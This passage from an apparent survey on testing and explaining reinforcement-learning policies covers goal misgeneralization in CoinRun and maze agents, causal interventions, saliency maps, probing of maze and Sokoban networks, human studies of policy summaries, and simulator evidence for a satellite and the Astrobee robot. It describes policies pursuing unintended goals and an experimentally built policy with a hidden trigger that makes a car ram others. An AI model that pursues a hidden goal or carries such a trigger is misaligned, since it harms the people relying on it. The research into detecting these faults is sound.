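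Changing the simulated world can show which features of a situation a policy responds to. Researchers need access to the policy network's internal state to learn how it turns those features into actions. They have only partly worked this out, in fairly small networks that play simple games.

### Two policies with the same test results

Suppose the spacecraft's policy receives a camera image instead of the eight numbers, and a flag marks the landing pad. In training, the flag always stands on flat ground, and all the other ground is too rough to land on. Two training runs produce two policies. One steers towards the flag and the other steers towards flat ground. The flag and the flat ground are always in the same place, so both policies can fire the same engines at the same moments:

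exec(x, π_flag) = exec(x, π_flat) for every test case x

The oracle checks only the trajectory, so it records the same failures for both policies, and they have the same failure rate and 3/n bound. If the tester draws test cases from the training distribution, even a million more landings won't distinguish the policies, because the flag is never on rough ground in that distribution.

The tester can tell the two policies apart with one landing by moving the flag to a rocky slope and leaving the flat ground where it was. One policy crashes on the slope, and the other lands safely far from the flag. Which policy is faulty depends on what the developer wanted. If the flag marks where a crew is waiting for supplies, landing safely far from it is also a failure.

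Moving the flag only partly explains the policy's behavior. A policy that flies to the slope may be responding to the flag, to anything red, or to any tall, thin object. The tester would need a red rock and an unpainted pole to tell these apart, and even then could always think of other explanations that fit the results. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

Two policies can compute their actions differently in ways that no test of behaviour can detect. The tiny network in the verification example computed the gap between drift and tilt as max(0, d − t) + max(0, t − d). Another network could compute it as max(d, t) − min(d, t), which gives the same number for every d and t, so the two policies would always act identically. Similarly, a decision tree that VIPER extracts from a network may choose the same actions through a different computation. A developer who only wants to know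 what the policy will do can ignore such differences, but they can matter if the developer retrains the policy, since the same new data may change the two networks in different ways.

### Policies that learned the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that the flag problem occurs in real policies. Its example was CoinRun, the platform game that Cobbe and colleagues had used to measure memorisation. A policy earns 10 points for reaching a coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly, the policy still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the policy keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to reach something other than the rewarded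 goal.

A policy that runs to the end of the level might be heading for the wall there or just moving right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. All 114 times the policy reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so the wall was not its target.

The learning algorithm had also trained a critic, a second network that predicts future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's values were highest at positions just before the wall. A developer who had used the critic to infer the policy's goal would therefore have got the wrong answer.

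Two of their other experiments used mazes:

- One policy learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.
- Another policy earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

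The CoinRun policies mostly ignored the coin, but it had some influence on them. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would miss an invisible coin, and the real policies missed the visible coin less often than that.

The problem shrinks when the coin is not always at the end of the level during training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made policies much less likely to run past it. Shah, Varma and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting policy collected coins anywhere. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a policy continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere and learned the intended goal without any information about reward on those levels.

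For the spacecraft, a few training landings with the flag on a slope might be enough. But all these remedies require someone to notice that two things always occur together in training, or at least to provide situations where they don't.

### Differences between training runs

Policies trained with different random seeds may earn the same reward but respond to different things. How much this matters seems to depend on the task. Langosco and colleagues report that their policies learned the same wrong goals with several seeds. They suggest that moving right is easier to learn than moving to the coin, which would lead most training runs to learn to move right.

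The Breakout policies that Betten and colleagues used for selecting tests had less in common, since most failures were specific to one policy. This is indirect evidence about why the policies act as they do, because two policies could fail the same test for different reasons. A developer can check more directly whether policies act for the same reasons by training several with different seeds, keeping those with similar rewards, and moving the coin for each.

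An explanation of one policy may not apply to another, even if both were trained with the same script and reward. A developer who retrains a policy should repeat the experiments that explained the old one.

### Changing one feature at a time

The permeable wall and the moved coin are controlled experiments. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general method for designing such experiments. The analyst treats the policy as a black box and uses the simulator to rewind a run, change one thing and let the policy continue. The paper's examples, from DeepMind, are small gridworlds.

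In the first example, a policy enters a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. The floor is either grass or sand. Policy A trained in mazes where the pill was always on the left with one type of floor and always on the right with the other. Policy B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. The table gives the estimated probability that each policy goes left.

| Situation | Policy A | Policy B |
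|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, floor matches as in A's training | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Analyst puts the pill on the left, either floor | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Analyst lays the "left" floor, pill on either side | 99.6% | 51.5% |

Both policies look perfect in the first row. The other rows show that A follows the floor and B follows the pill.

The difference between the first two rows is the difference between observing and intervening. Causal theorists write "do" for a value that the analyst sets:

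P(left | do(pill left)) = P(left | matching floor, pill left) × P(matching floor) + P(left | other floor, pill left) × P(other floor)

If each floor is equally common, a policy that always follows the floor scores 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, close to A's 53.6%. In A's training mazes, a pill on the left always came with the matching floor, so the first term has a weight of 1 and the same policy scores 100%. Observing A in those mazes could not supply the second term, because the mismatched combination of pill and floor never occurred, so the analyst had to create it.

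Another experiment tested where a policy keeps information. The floor at the start of a wide corridor shows which way to turn at the end, but the policy can see only one tile in each direction, so it has to keep that information as it moves. Two policies, one with an internal memory and one without, each turned the right way in at least 97% of runs. Near the end of the corridor, the researchers pushed each policy to the opposite wall.

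After the push, the policy with a memory still turned the right way 99.6% of the time. The other policy did so 10.7% of the time for one cue and 0.4% for the other. It had been walking along the wall on the correct side and following that wall to the turn, so its position was its only record of the cue. A developer who saw only the successful runs could easily have assumed that it remembered the floor. A real robot using this policy might fail after a bump in the corridor.

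Two policies can also succeed equally often in different ways. In a room with a key and a door, both policies reached the reward behind the door in about 98% or 99% of runs. Déletang and colleagues then controlled whether the door was open or closed. When it was closed, both policies almost always picked up the key. When it was open, one policy still picked up the key in 99.6% of runs, and the other did so in 51.3%. The first had trained only with closed doors and didn't respond to the state of the door. The researchers describe the second as appearing to take the key only when it needs it, but it often took the key even when the door was open.

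These experiments are good evidence that the method works when the analyst has the right hypothesis, but weaker evidence that an analyst would find it, because the researchers had deliberately trained the policies to differ. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that thinking of the right hypotheses takes ingenuity and work, and they don't know how to automate it. Grass and sand are easy to spot in a small maze, but a driving policy might rely on the length of the shadows or the colour of a kerb, which analysts might not think to change.

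### Explaining a habit

A single action can be unremarkable even when the pattern it belongs to needs explaining. In *BXRL* (behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning), Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) imagine a music service that plays the same pop song in response to 10% of all requests. No individual choice is clearly wrong, so explaining one wouldn't help. The paper defines a behaviour as something that recurs across runs, that a policy can show strongly or weakly, and that concerns only certain situations or actions.

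It expresses a behaviour as a function m that gives each policy a number, with higher numbers for policies that show the behaviour more strongly. For the spacecraft, a developer could collect observations in which the craft is drifting fast and tilting steeply, and compute:

m(π) = average probability that π fires the wrong engine in these observations

If the current policy scores 0.7 and a version from earlier in training scored 0.2, the habit has grown. Computing m requires no simulation because it uses only the policy's action probabilities. m therefore doesn't measure how often the craft gets into these situations, so a policy with a high score could still have a low failure rate.

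A measure can also compare two observations:

m(π) = π(left engine | o₁) − π(left engine | o₂)

If o₁ and o₂ differ only in the tilt reading, this is the effect of the tilt reading on the choice of engine. The developer could then ask why the effect is large.

Rachum and colleagues propose adapting existing methods to answer such questions. One method would search the training records for the experiences that produced the habit. Each record pushes the network's parameters in some direction, and calculus gives the direction that would increase m. The influence of a record is the dot product of the two directions, which is positive if the record strengthened the habit. This method covers only one round of training at a time, so it misses the effect of a record that changes the policy in a way that leads it to new experiences later.

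A second adaptation would hide combinations of the policy's inputs and calculate how much each input contributes to m. The spacecraft policy's eight inputs have 256 combinations, which is manageable, but an exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about 20 inputs. A third would search for the smallest change to the policy that brings m down to a chosen level, and show the situations in which the policy's actions had to change.

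The paper doesn't implement any of the three, so it helps more with stating questions than with answering them. Its demonstration uses a simulated car on a four-lane road. Rachum and colleagues picked six observations in which the car had turned or accelerated into a crash, and measured how likely the policy was to repeat those actions as training went on. By 4 million training steps, the policy had learned to slow down and keep right, and it survived 85% of the time. After that it sped up and crashed more often, because the extra speed earned more reward than the crashes lost. This explanation is convincing, but the researchers found it by comparing the parts of the reward, without needing the behaviour measure.

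The choice of observations can also mislead. If a developer measures overtaking by how often a policy changes lanes 20 metres behind another car, a policy that overtakes at 10 metres will get a low score. A policy may also act arbitrarily in situations it never reaches, so a developer who includes those situations in the measure could find a habit that never appears on the road.

### Testing saliency maps

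A saliency map is a heat map laid over the image that a policy receives. In one common method, software blurs each part of the image in turn and colours that part according to how much the policy's output changes. The map seems to show which parts of the image the policy relies on, and researchers have often used such maps to explain a policy's actions.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims of this kind in 11 papers. Further experiments accompanied only three of them. Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own with TOYBOX, the rewritten Atari games that Foley and colleagues had built:

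- In Breakout, the map was bright around a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the policy aimed the ball at tunnels. The gap should then stay bright wherever it is. When the researchers shifted the bricks, it became dimmer in one direction and brighter in the other. Foley and colleagues had already rejected the tunnel explanation for other policies.
- In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was bright almost all the time. Altering the displayed score in four ways hurt the policy's performance by different amounts, but the brightness followed much the same pattern each time. The score did affect the policy, but the map couldn't show which changes would do the most harm.
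- Also in Amidar, enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames found no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their brightness. The pattern was probably an illusion.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them. A map of a single Breakout frame can't show whether the policy responds to tunnels in general or only to the one in that frame, and a developer would need to know this to predict what the policy does next. The Breakout test doesn't prove that the original map was wrong about the tunnel it showed, since the policy might respond only to tunnels on one side of the screen.

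Blurring a patch of the screen creates an image that the game would never draw, so the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how the network plays. Changing the game's state and letting the game draw the new image avoids this problem.

### Changes inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internal workings of one of the policies that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

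The researchers first tried to predict from behaviour alone whether the policy would go to the cheese or the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the policy had to choose between the two. Three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The policy was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. These statistics leave many choices unexplained, and they don't show whether anything inside the network represents the position of the cheese.

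About halfway through the network, its internal state consists of 128 grids, or channels, of 16 × 16 numbers. In 11 of them, the researchers saw high values that moved when the cheese moved. To test whether the network used these values, they ran it on one maze but replaced the 11 grids with those from a run on a second maze. If the grids mainly carry the position of the cheese, this should change the policy's preferred action only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, the preferred action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

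They then raised a single number in one grid, out of 32,768 in all. The policy often walked to the corresponding place in the maze, although nothing was there. This is strong evidence that the network uses the grid to decide where to go.

The edited grids only partly explain how the network tracks the cheese. Mini and colleagues scored each edit by the average probability of the steps leading directly to the chosen square. Editing one grid scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695, but moving the cheese itself scored higher than either, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they didn't find. They also calculated how the internal state differs with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the policy much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect, which wouldn't be expected if the difference were a simple "cheese signal".

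Sokoban is a harder test, because the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues trained a network that solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, and they inferred that it was planning. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) point out that Guez and colleagues didn't define planning precisely. The network might store a single plan and improve it, or generate several plans and choose the best, and extra time would help in either case.

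They trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from a network's internal state. One probe predicted the direction in which each box would move, up to 50 steps ahead, with over 90% accuracy. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use, so the researchers also edited the internal state h:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

p contains the probe's weights for a particular direction, and h·p is the probe's score for that direction. If the score is 12 and α is 30, the formula makes the smallest change to h that raises the score to 30. If the network uses this information as its plan, the box should now move in the new direction.

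| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (maximum 100) | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |

The last two probes predicted fairly well, but editing the representations they decoded had little effect. A probe's accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence about causes, for much the same reason that a saliency map is. The box-direction edits often failed when the new push would have trapped a box. Taufeeque and colleagues also applied a much easier standard, trying all three alternative directions and counting a success if any one worked without trapping the box. The success rate then rose to 82.5%.

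The study also explains why the player sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which could look like a fault because every step reduces its reward. The network's stored plan changed 60% faster during the circles than at other times, which suggests that circling gives the network more time to compute. To check this, the researchers trained the network with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than a move. The network then replaced some of its circling with waiting, and spent the same total time on the two.

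They found no sign that the network compares complete plans before choosing one, but they have low confidence in this result because the network could be comparing plans in a form their probes didn't detect. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer. Certain channels in the network store the direction in which a box will be pushed from each square. The connections between these channels extend the plan one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative values mark the obstacles. A record of the network's moves could not have shown that it plans in both directions, because a network that planned only forwards could make the same moves.

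### Causal questions that a simulator can answer

A tester with no access to the network can still answer some causal questions. Consider again the spacecraft that is both drifting fast and tilting steeply when it fires the wrong engine. The tester can create all four combinations of drift and tilt, keep everything else the same, and record how often the policy fires the wrong engine. Here are some invented results:

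| | Slight tilt | Steep tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | 2% | 3% |
| Fast drift | 4% | 91% |

Neither drift nor tilt alone causes the error, so the developer should add training landings that combine them. If the whole right-hand column had been high, tilt alone would have been the cause.

Experiments like this can show whether an action depends on a feature, whether a policy relies on memory or on its position, and whether it needs an intermediate step such as fetching a key. The answers apply to the situations and features that the tester varied. They don't show how the network combines drift and tilt. Finding that out would require the kind of access that the maze and Sokoban researchers had.

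The tester must also watch for unintended changes. Altering only the tilt reading tests how the policy uses that reading. Tilting the craft itself also makes the landing harder, so a crash might not be due to the policy's decision. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it accidentally changes other relevant features. They also warn that repeated interventions work badly on policies with memory, which can carry the effects of one change into the next test.

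Sometimes the tester has a record of one run and no way to replay it, for instance after an accident with a supplier's policy. Déletang and colleagues studied such a case, in which an unknown policy had picked up a red reward in one of two identical rooms. They estimated a 99.2% probability that it would also have chosen red in the other room. This estimate assumed that the policy was one of two known types, one trained to collect red rewards and the other green. If the policy had instead learned to prefer red in the recorded room and green in the other, the recorded run would look the same, but the estimate would be wrong.

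## Studies of people who watch simulated runs

Many people who have to judge a policy can't run interventions or examine its network, and may have only recordings of simulated runs. In controlled studies, well-chosen recordings have helped people pick the better of two policies and notice when an update made a policy worse. But viewers' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. Most of the studies also used simple games and participants with no testing experience.

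### What to ask the viewer

A viewer who calls a recording helpful may still have misunderstood the policy, so asking viewers what the policy will do in a situation they haven't seen is more informative. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a study in which participants learned about two simulated robots in small grids, then predicted the robots' actions in new grids. One robot loses reward in mud and gains it at recharge stations. The researchers drew these as yellow squares and green hexagons so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about mud.

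*ReShap* (2026) measures prediction and trust in separate tasks. In one, participants predict an Atari policy's next action from a simplified, readable version of the policy. In the other, they watch clips and rate how much they trust each policy's decisions. The prediction task tests whether people can follow the simplified version, which, like an extracted decision tree, may not match the original network.

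Ratings can also depend on how well people think they have done. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about teams of policies, and the researchers told them their scores before asking for ratings. People answered more accurately with a summary that showed how the team coordinated than with one that showed each member's most likely sequence of tasks. The simpler summary can mislead. If one robot uses the left door in 55% of runs and another uses it in 60%, the summary would show both going left, even though they might both do so in only 15% of runs because they usually avoid each other.

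### Noticing that an update made a policy worse

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether people can tell if a retrained policy is better than the old one. The 280 participants watched a policy collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small board, and corrected actions they disagreed with. The software then proposed the ready-made policy that best matched their corrections. One group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had just made corrections, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and had to accept every update.

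When an update lowered the average score over 18 boards, people who saw the widest-difference board rejected it 72.7% of the time. People who saw the board they had corrected rejected it 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. The software had chosen the new policy because it matched their corrections on that board, so the policy often looked good there. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the score on the corrected board and 65% improved the average. Judging a retrained policy by the tests used to retrain it has the same weakness.

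The problem didn't show up in participants' ratings. The three groups gave the demonstrations similar overall ratings, and people who saw the corrected board gave the highest ratings for how well they could see the effect of their feedback.

However, the software needs both policies' scores on many boards to find the one with the widest difference. A developer with those scores could compare the averages instead. The chosen board can also mislead. If a new policy scores one point lower on 17 boards and ten points higher on an 18th, it is worse on average, but the demonstration would show the one board where it did better. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing boards may not work as well elsewhere and their participants weren't experts.

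### Choosing clips by importance

Most of a run is uneventful, so a viewer needs a summary. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual aim as a limited number of informative sequences that give an overview of a policy's strengths and weaknesses. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, chose the sequences by how much depends on the next action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

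I(s) is the importance of state s. Q(s, a) is the estimated total reward if the policy takes action a in s and then continues as usual. The maximum and minimum are over all available actions. For a policy that always takes its highest-valued action, I(s) is the same quantity VIPER uses to give more weight to the training examples that matter most.

Suppose the spacecraft is high above the pad, and the four actions have estimated values between 240 and 245. The importance of that moment is 5. When the spacecraft is near the ground and falling fast, firing the main engine has an estimated value of 200 and doing nothing has an estimated value of −100, so the importance is 300. HIGHLIGHTS would show the second moment.

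In the experiments, the software ran 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man, kept the five most important moments, and made a clip of 40 states around each. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, which leaves room for different kinds of moments.

Amir and Amir made summaries of three policies with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. They showed people two summaries at a time and asked which policy should play on their behalf, with a bonus for choosing the better one. In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. For example, if 60% of choices were correct with random clips, about 78% would be correct with HIGHLIGHTS. Clips from the start of the game did worst and even misled people comparing the best policy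 with the weakest, probably because the best policy took more risks early on.

In a second experiment, with 48 participants, people chose correctly significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident in their choices. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

The researchers hid the game score so that people had to judge the play itself. That makes sense in an experiment, but a developer choosing between these policies would compare their average scores and wouldn't need the clips. Summaries are more useful for qualities that the score doesn't measure, and the experiment didn't test whether viewers could recognise those.

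A summary of striking moments also gives viewers little information about how often they happen. One policy might get into serious danger in 5 of 50 landings and another in all 50, yet HIGHLIGHTS could show five dangerous moments from each. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is.

The importance score uses the policy's own value estimates, which is a more serious problem for safety. Suppose the estimates wrongly rate all four actions as safe in the corner where the spacecraft crashes. The importance there is then close to zero, so the summary may leave out the fault a viewer most needs to see. Amir and Amir recognise that poor policies may overlook important states and suggest combining the estimates of several policies.

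### Adding heat maps to the clips

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether viewers also benefit from saliency maps laid over the clips. They trained three Pac-Man policies: one rewarded with the ordinary score, one rewarded only for power pills, and one given an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

Each of 133 participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or randomly chosen ones, with or without saliency maps. They described each policy's strategy, chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to it, and compared the policies' performance. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were better at both understanding each policy and comparing the policies, and they were more satisfied.

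The saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although they helped people somewhat to identify what information a policy used. This fits the doubts Atrey and colleagues raised about such maps. Huber and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people understood a policy better when they saw its predicted reward split into parts, such as points gained and damage suffered. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines HIGHLIGHTS with this method instead of with saliency maps.

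Huber and colleagues had to change the importance formula because their version of the game has nine actions, and the policies hardly ever tried some of them, which made the lowest value estimates unreliable. They used the difference between the highest and second-highest values instead. But the new formula can rate a moment as unimportant even when every move except "left" and "up-left" leads into a ghost, because those two moves often have the same effect and so can have almost equal values.

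### Choosing clips by disagreement or behaviour

Two good policies may find the same moments important and act in the same way, which makes their summaries hard to tell apart. Amitai and Amir therefore proposed showing the moments where two policies choose different actions. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) sets out the procedure. The software runs policy A and checks at every step what policy B would do. A disagreement is any state s where:

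π_A(s) ≠ π_B(s)

From that state, the software runs each policy separately for k steps and records where each one ends up. It then returns to policy A's run and looks for the next disagreement.

*I Don't Think So* (2021) reports experiments in which these summaries helped people identify the better policy when there was one. But the procedure finds only disagreements along policy A's path. If policy B would have flown the spacecraft into a different part of the sky and crashed, the viewer might never see the crash. Running the procedure again along policy B's path would help.

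The comparison also needs a limited set of actions. Commands to a robot arm's motors can take any value in a range, so two policies' commands almost always differ slightly. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) handles this by measuring how far apart the policies' actions are.

A viewer may instead want examples of a particular behaviour, such as jerky movement. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, find them by sampling from a probability distribution given by Bayes' rule:

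p(x | behaviour) ∝ D(x) × p(behaviour | x)

D(x) is the probability of situation x under the stated distribution, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Situations appear often in the sample if they are common, usually produce the behaviour, or both.

Suppose 5% of spacecraft landings begin with a hard push, and 60% of those are jerky. The other 95% begin with a gentle push, and 2% of those are jerky. Jerky landings that begin with a hard push then make up 3% of all landings, and those that begin with a gentle push make up 1.9%. A random sample of jerky landings would therefore contain about 61% hard pushes and 39% gentle ones. A search for the jerkiest possible landing might show only hard pushes, so the developer wouldn't learn that gentle ones can also cause jerky landings. The sample shows typical jerky landings, but the viewer still needs a separate figure for how common they are, here 4.9%.

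Zhou and colleagues used the method to analyse three kinds of robot controller, including neural networks, on navigation and arm-reaching tasks.

### Letting the viewer ask for clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets viewers follow up a suspicion by requesting clips through drop-down menus, which a fixed summary doesn't allow. For a simulated car on a motorway, a viewer can ask for runs that begin in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4. The software turns the request into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded runs for matches.

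To create a fault with a known cause, the researchers joined two policies. The first drove the car normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. The second then steered it toward other cars to hit them. Thirteen graduate students had to identify the trigger. After watching two example clips, they proposed triggers and checked them with either ASQ-IT or a HIGHLIGHTS summary.

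| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 5 |
| Proposed the exact trigger at first | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

Three of the HIGHLIGHTS users proposed the right trigger and then abandoned it for a less precise answer. They couldn't request the clips that would have ruled out the alternatives. One said that even 100 more videos of the same behaviour wouldn't help, because they needed a way to refute the idea. This is a convincing account of why control over the clips matters. The numbers are much weaker evidence, since chance alone would give ASQ-IT a lead at least this large about three times in ten.

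Amitai and colleagues judged that six of the eight ASQ-IT users changed their confidence for good reasons, such as failing to find the exact answer. Another user became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

No query can find a trigger that does not appear in the recorded runs. The participants also knew that the car had a fault, which made their task easier than judging a policy that may have no fault.

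### Checking written rules

A person may also have to judge a policy by the rules it is supposed to follow, which ROVER, the method for regulators, expresses in signal temporal logic. Researchers often call such rules easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that made similar claims about temporal logic, and none had tested those claims on anyone other than the papers' own authors.

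In one test, 62 people each saw 30 starting positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each position came with a set of rules for the blue team, and participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could obey the rules.

The average score was 45%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. People were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win and usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Someone who does this could approve a safety rule for the spacecraft without noticing that hovering forever also obeys it.

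Participants preferred rules written out in English to formulas and decision trees, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The 13 people who knew formal methods were highly confident, and no less so when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly less confident in their wrong answers, but the difference was too small to be useful.

People had far less trouble with ASQ-IT's formulas. In a separate study, untrained people matched its menu queries to clips and written descriptions, and about 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions. But they only had to understand one description at a time, whereas Siu and colleagues asked about every plan the rules allowed. Siu and colleagues propose showing example runs next to the rules. A simulator could supply these, and the most useful examples would be runs that obey every rule and still fail.

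People may do better at writing rules for software to check. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) adapted CheckList, a method for testing language software, to a program that plays the strategy game Tug-of-War. The program chooses its moves by predicting how the game will continue. A tester writes a rule that the predictions should obey, such as "a base never regains health", and the testing software lists every violation.

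The program's developers tried this on one game it had lost. In 26,540 of 103,520 predicted changes, one of the enemy's bases gained health, which the game doesn't allow. The program won 80% to 90% of its games, so even a very common error in its predictions didn't usually make it lose.

After a half-hour tutorial, seven graduate students then used the tool for about an hour and a half each. They wrote 126 rules, of which 98 followed from the rules of the game and 12 described things that usually hold. The other 16 were wrong, so any violations of them would have been false alarms. The students found flaws that the developers hadn't known about, including predictions that a side could still win after it had lost. Lam and colleagues had no comparison group that only watched games, so the study can't show how many of these flaws people would have found just by watching.

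The tool needs predictions that people can read, such as the number of troops or the health of a base. The spacecraft policy outputs only a choice of engine, so a tester would have no predictions to check.

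## Simulation evidence in deployed systems and assurance cases

Developers have moved policies from simulators to a satellite, a robot on the International Space Station and a fighter jet. Good simulator results gave them a reason to try each policy on real equipment. Where they explained why the trial was safe, they relied more on measures such as limits enforced by separate software or a pilot who could take over than on the simulator results.

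An assurance case is a written argument that links each claim to its evidence. New rules on automated driving require manufacturers to produce one and to show that their simulators are credible.

### A satellite controller trained on the ground

Two German universities developed InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram research satellite. It turns by changing the speed of three internal wheels, because speeding up a wheel in one direction rotates the satellite in the other. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a policy entirely in simulation to point the satellite in a chosen direction. Once a second, the policy receives measurements such as the pointing error and the wheel speeds, and chooses a torque for each wheel.

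The researchers varied the simulator during training, for instance by changing the satellite's resistance to rotation by up to 15% on each axis and adding 20% more sensor noise than they had measured in a vacuum chamber. The real wheels still behaved in ways the simulator didn't reproduce. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after start-up, and wheels also stopped responding near zero speed. A speed reading once jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute while the satellite's motion stayed the same.

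The policy handled these faults but needed more time. A turn counted as settled once the error on every axis had stayed below 1° for at least 15 seconds.

| Turns, December 2025 | Average settling time, simulator | Average settling time, orbit | Policy settled in orbit | Existing controller settled in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, six of them identical | 34 s | 66 s | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
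| Six different turns | 50 s | 87 s | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The simulator predicted the policy's final accuracy well but was poor at predicting how quickly it settled. Had the policy been required to settle within a minute, it would have passed all seven turns of the first set in simulation but only three in orbit.

The existing controller's poor results mean little, because nobody had tuned it for precision and the satellite's original mission never required accuracy better than 17°. The evidence for the policy is also limited. The satellite has no star tracker, so the reported errors come from the same gyroscopes that the policy relies on, and a slow drift in them would turn the satellite without appearing in those errors. Even if the policy's 13 successes were independent, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 21%.

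For safety, the trial relied on a separate program called the Safety Cage, which ran in parallel with the policy and would shut it down if the satellite rotated faster than 20° per second or broke another limit. The software also capped the wheels at 1,500 revolutions per minute on two axes and 700 on the third, although they can reach 16,400. Unsupervised experiments ended after 15 minutes.

After a shutdown, the satellite would do nothing until an operator reset it, rather than switch to its old controller. This is safe because its solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles. The Safety Cage never had to intervene, so the flights are no evidence that it would have worked.

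After finding the wheel faults, Djebko and colleagues left them out of the simulator because they wanted to show that the policy could cope without further training. A developer preparing an assurance case should add the faults to the simulator and rerun the tests.

### A robot on the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that flies around inside the space station using fans. Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, replaced its standard motion controller with a policy and tested it in four settings:

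- In the simulator used for training, the policy reached about 92% of random goals to within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees.
- In NASA's own Astrobee simulator, which runs the same control code as the real robot, it completed a half-metre undocking move, even when the researchers made the robot several kilograms lighter.
- In a NASA laboratory, the real robot floated on air above a granite table and undocked with and without an arm attached.
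- On the station, it undocked, rotated, moved to a new position and docked again.

Each stage of the sequence exposes different errors. A mistake in how the policy connects to the flight software could show up in NASA's simulator. The granite table adds real fans and sensors, but the robot can only slide in two directions and turn about one axis. On the station, the robot stopped short of its half-metre target when undocking but stayed within the permitted error.

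Simulation was particularly useful for rejecting a bad policy. One trained without a gradual increase in difficulty reached fewer than 10% of the goals, and the researchers never put it on the robot.

The flights give much less information about reliability, because a policy that misses 8% of its goals still has a 72% chance of completing four moves in a row. A missed goal isn't necessarily dangerous, so a safety claim would need a separate count of collisions. The paper reports no such count and describes no run-time monitor.

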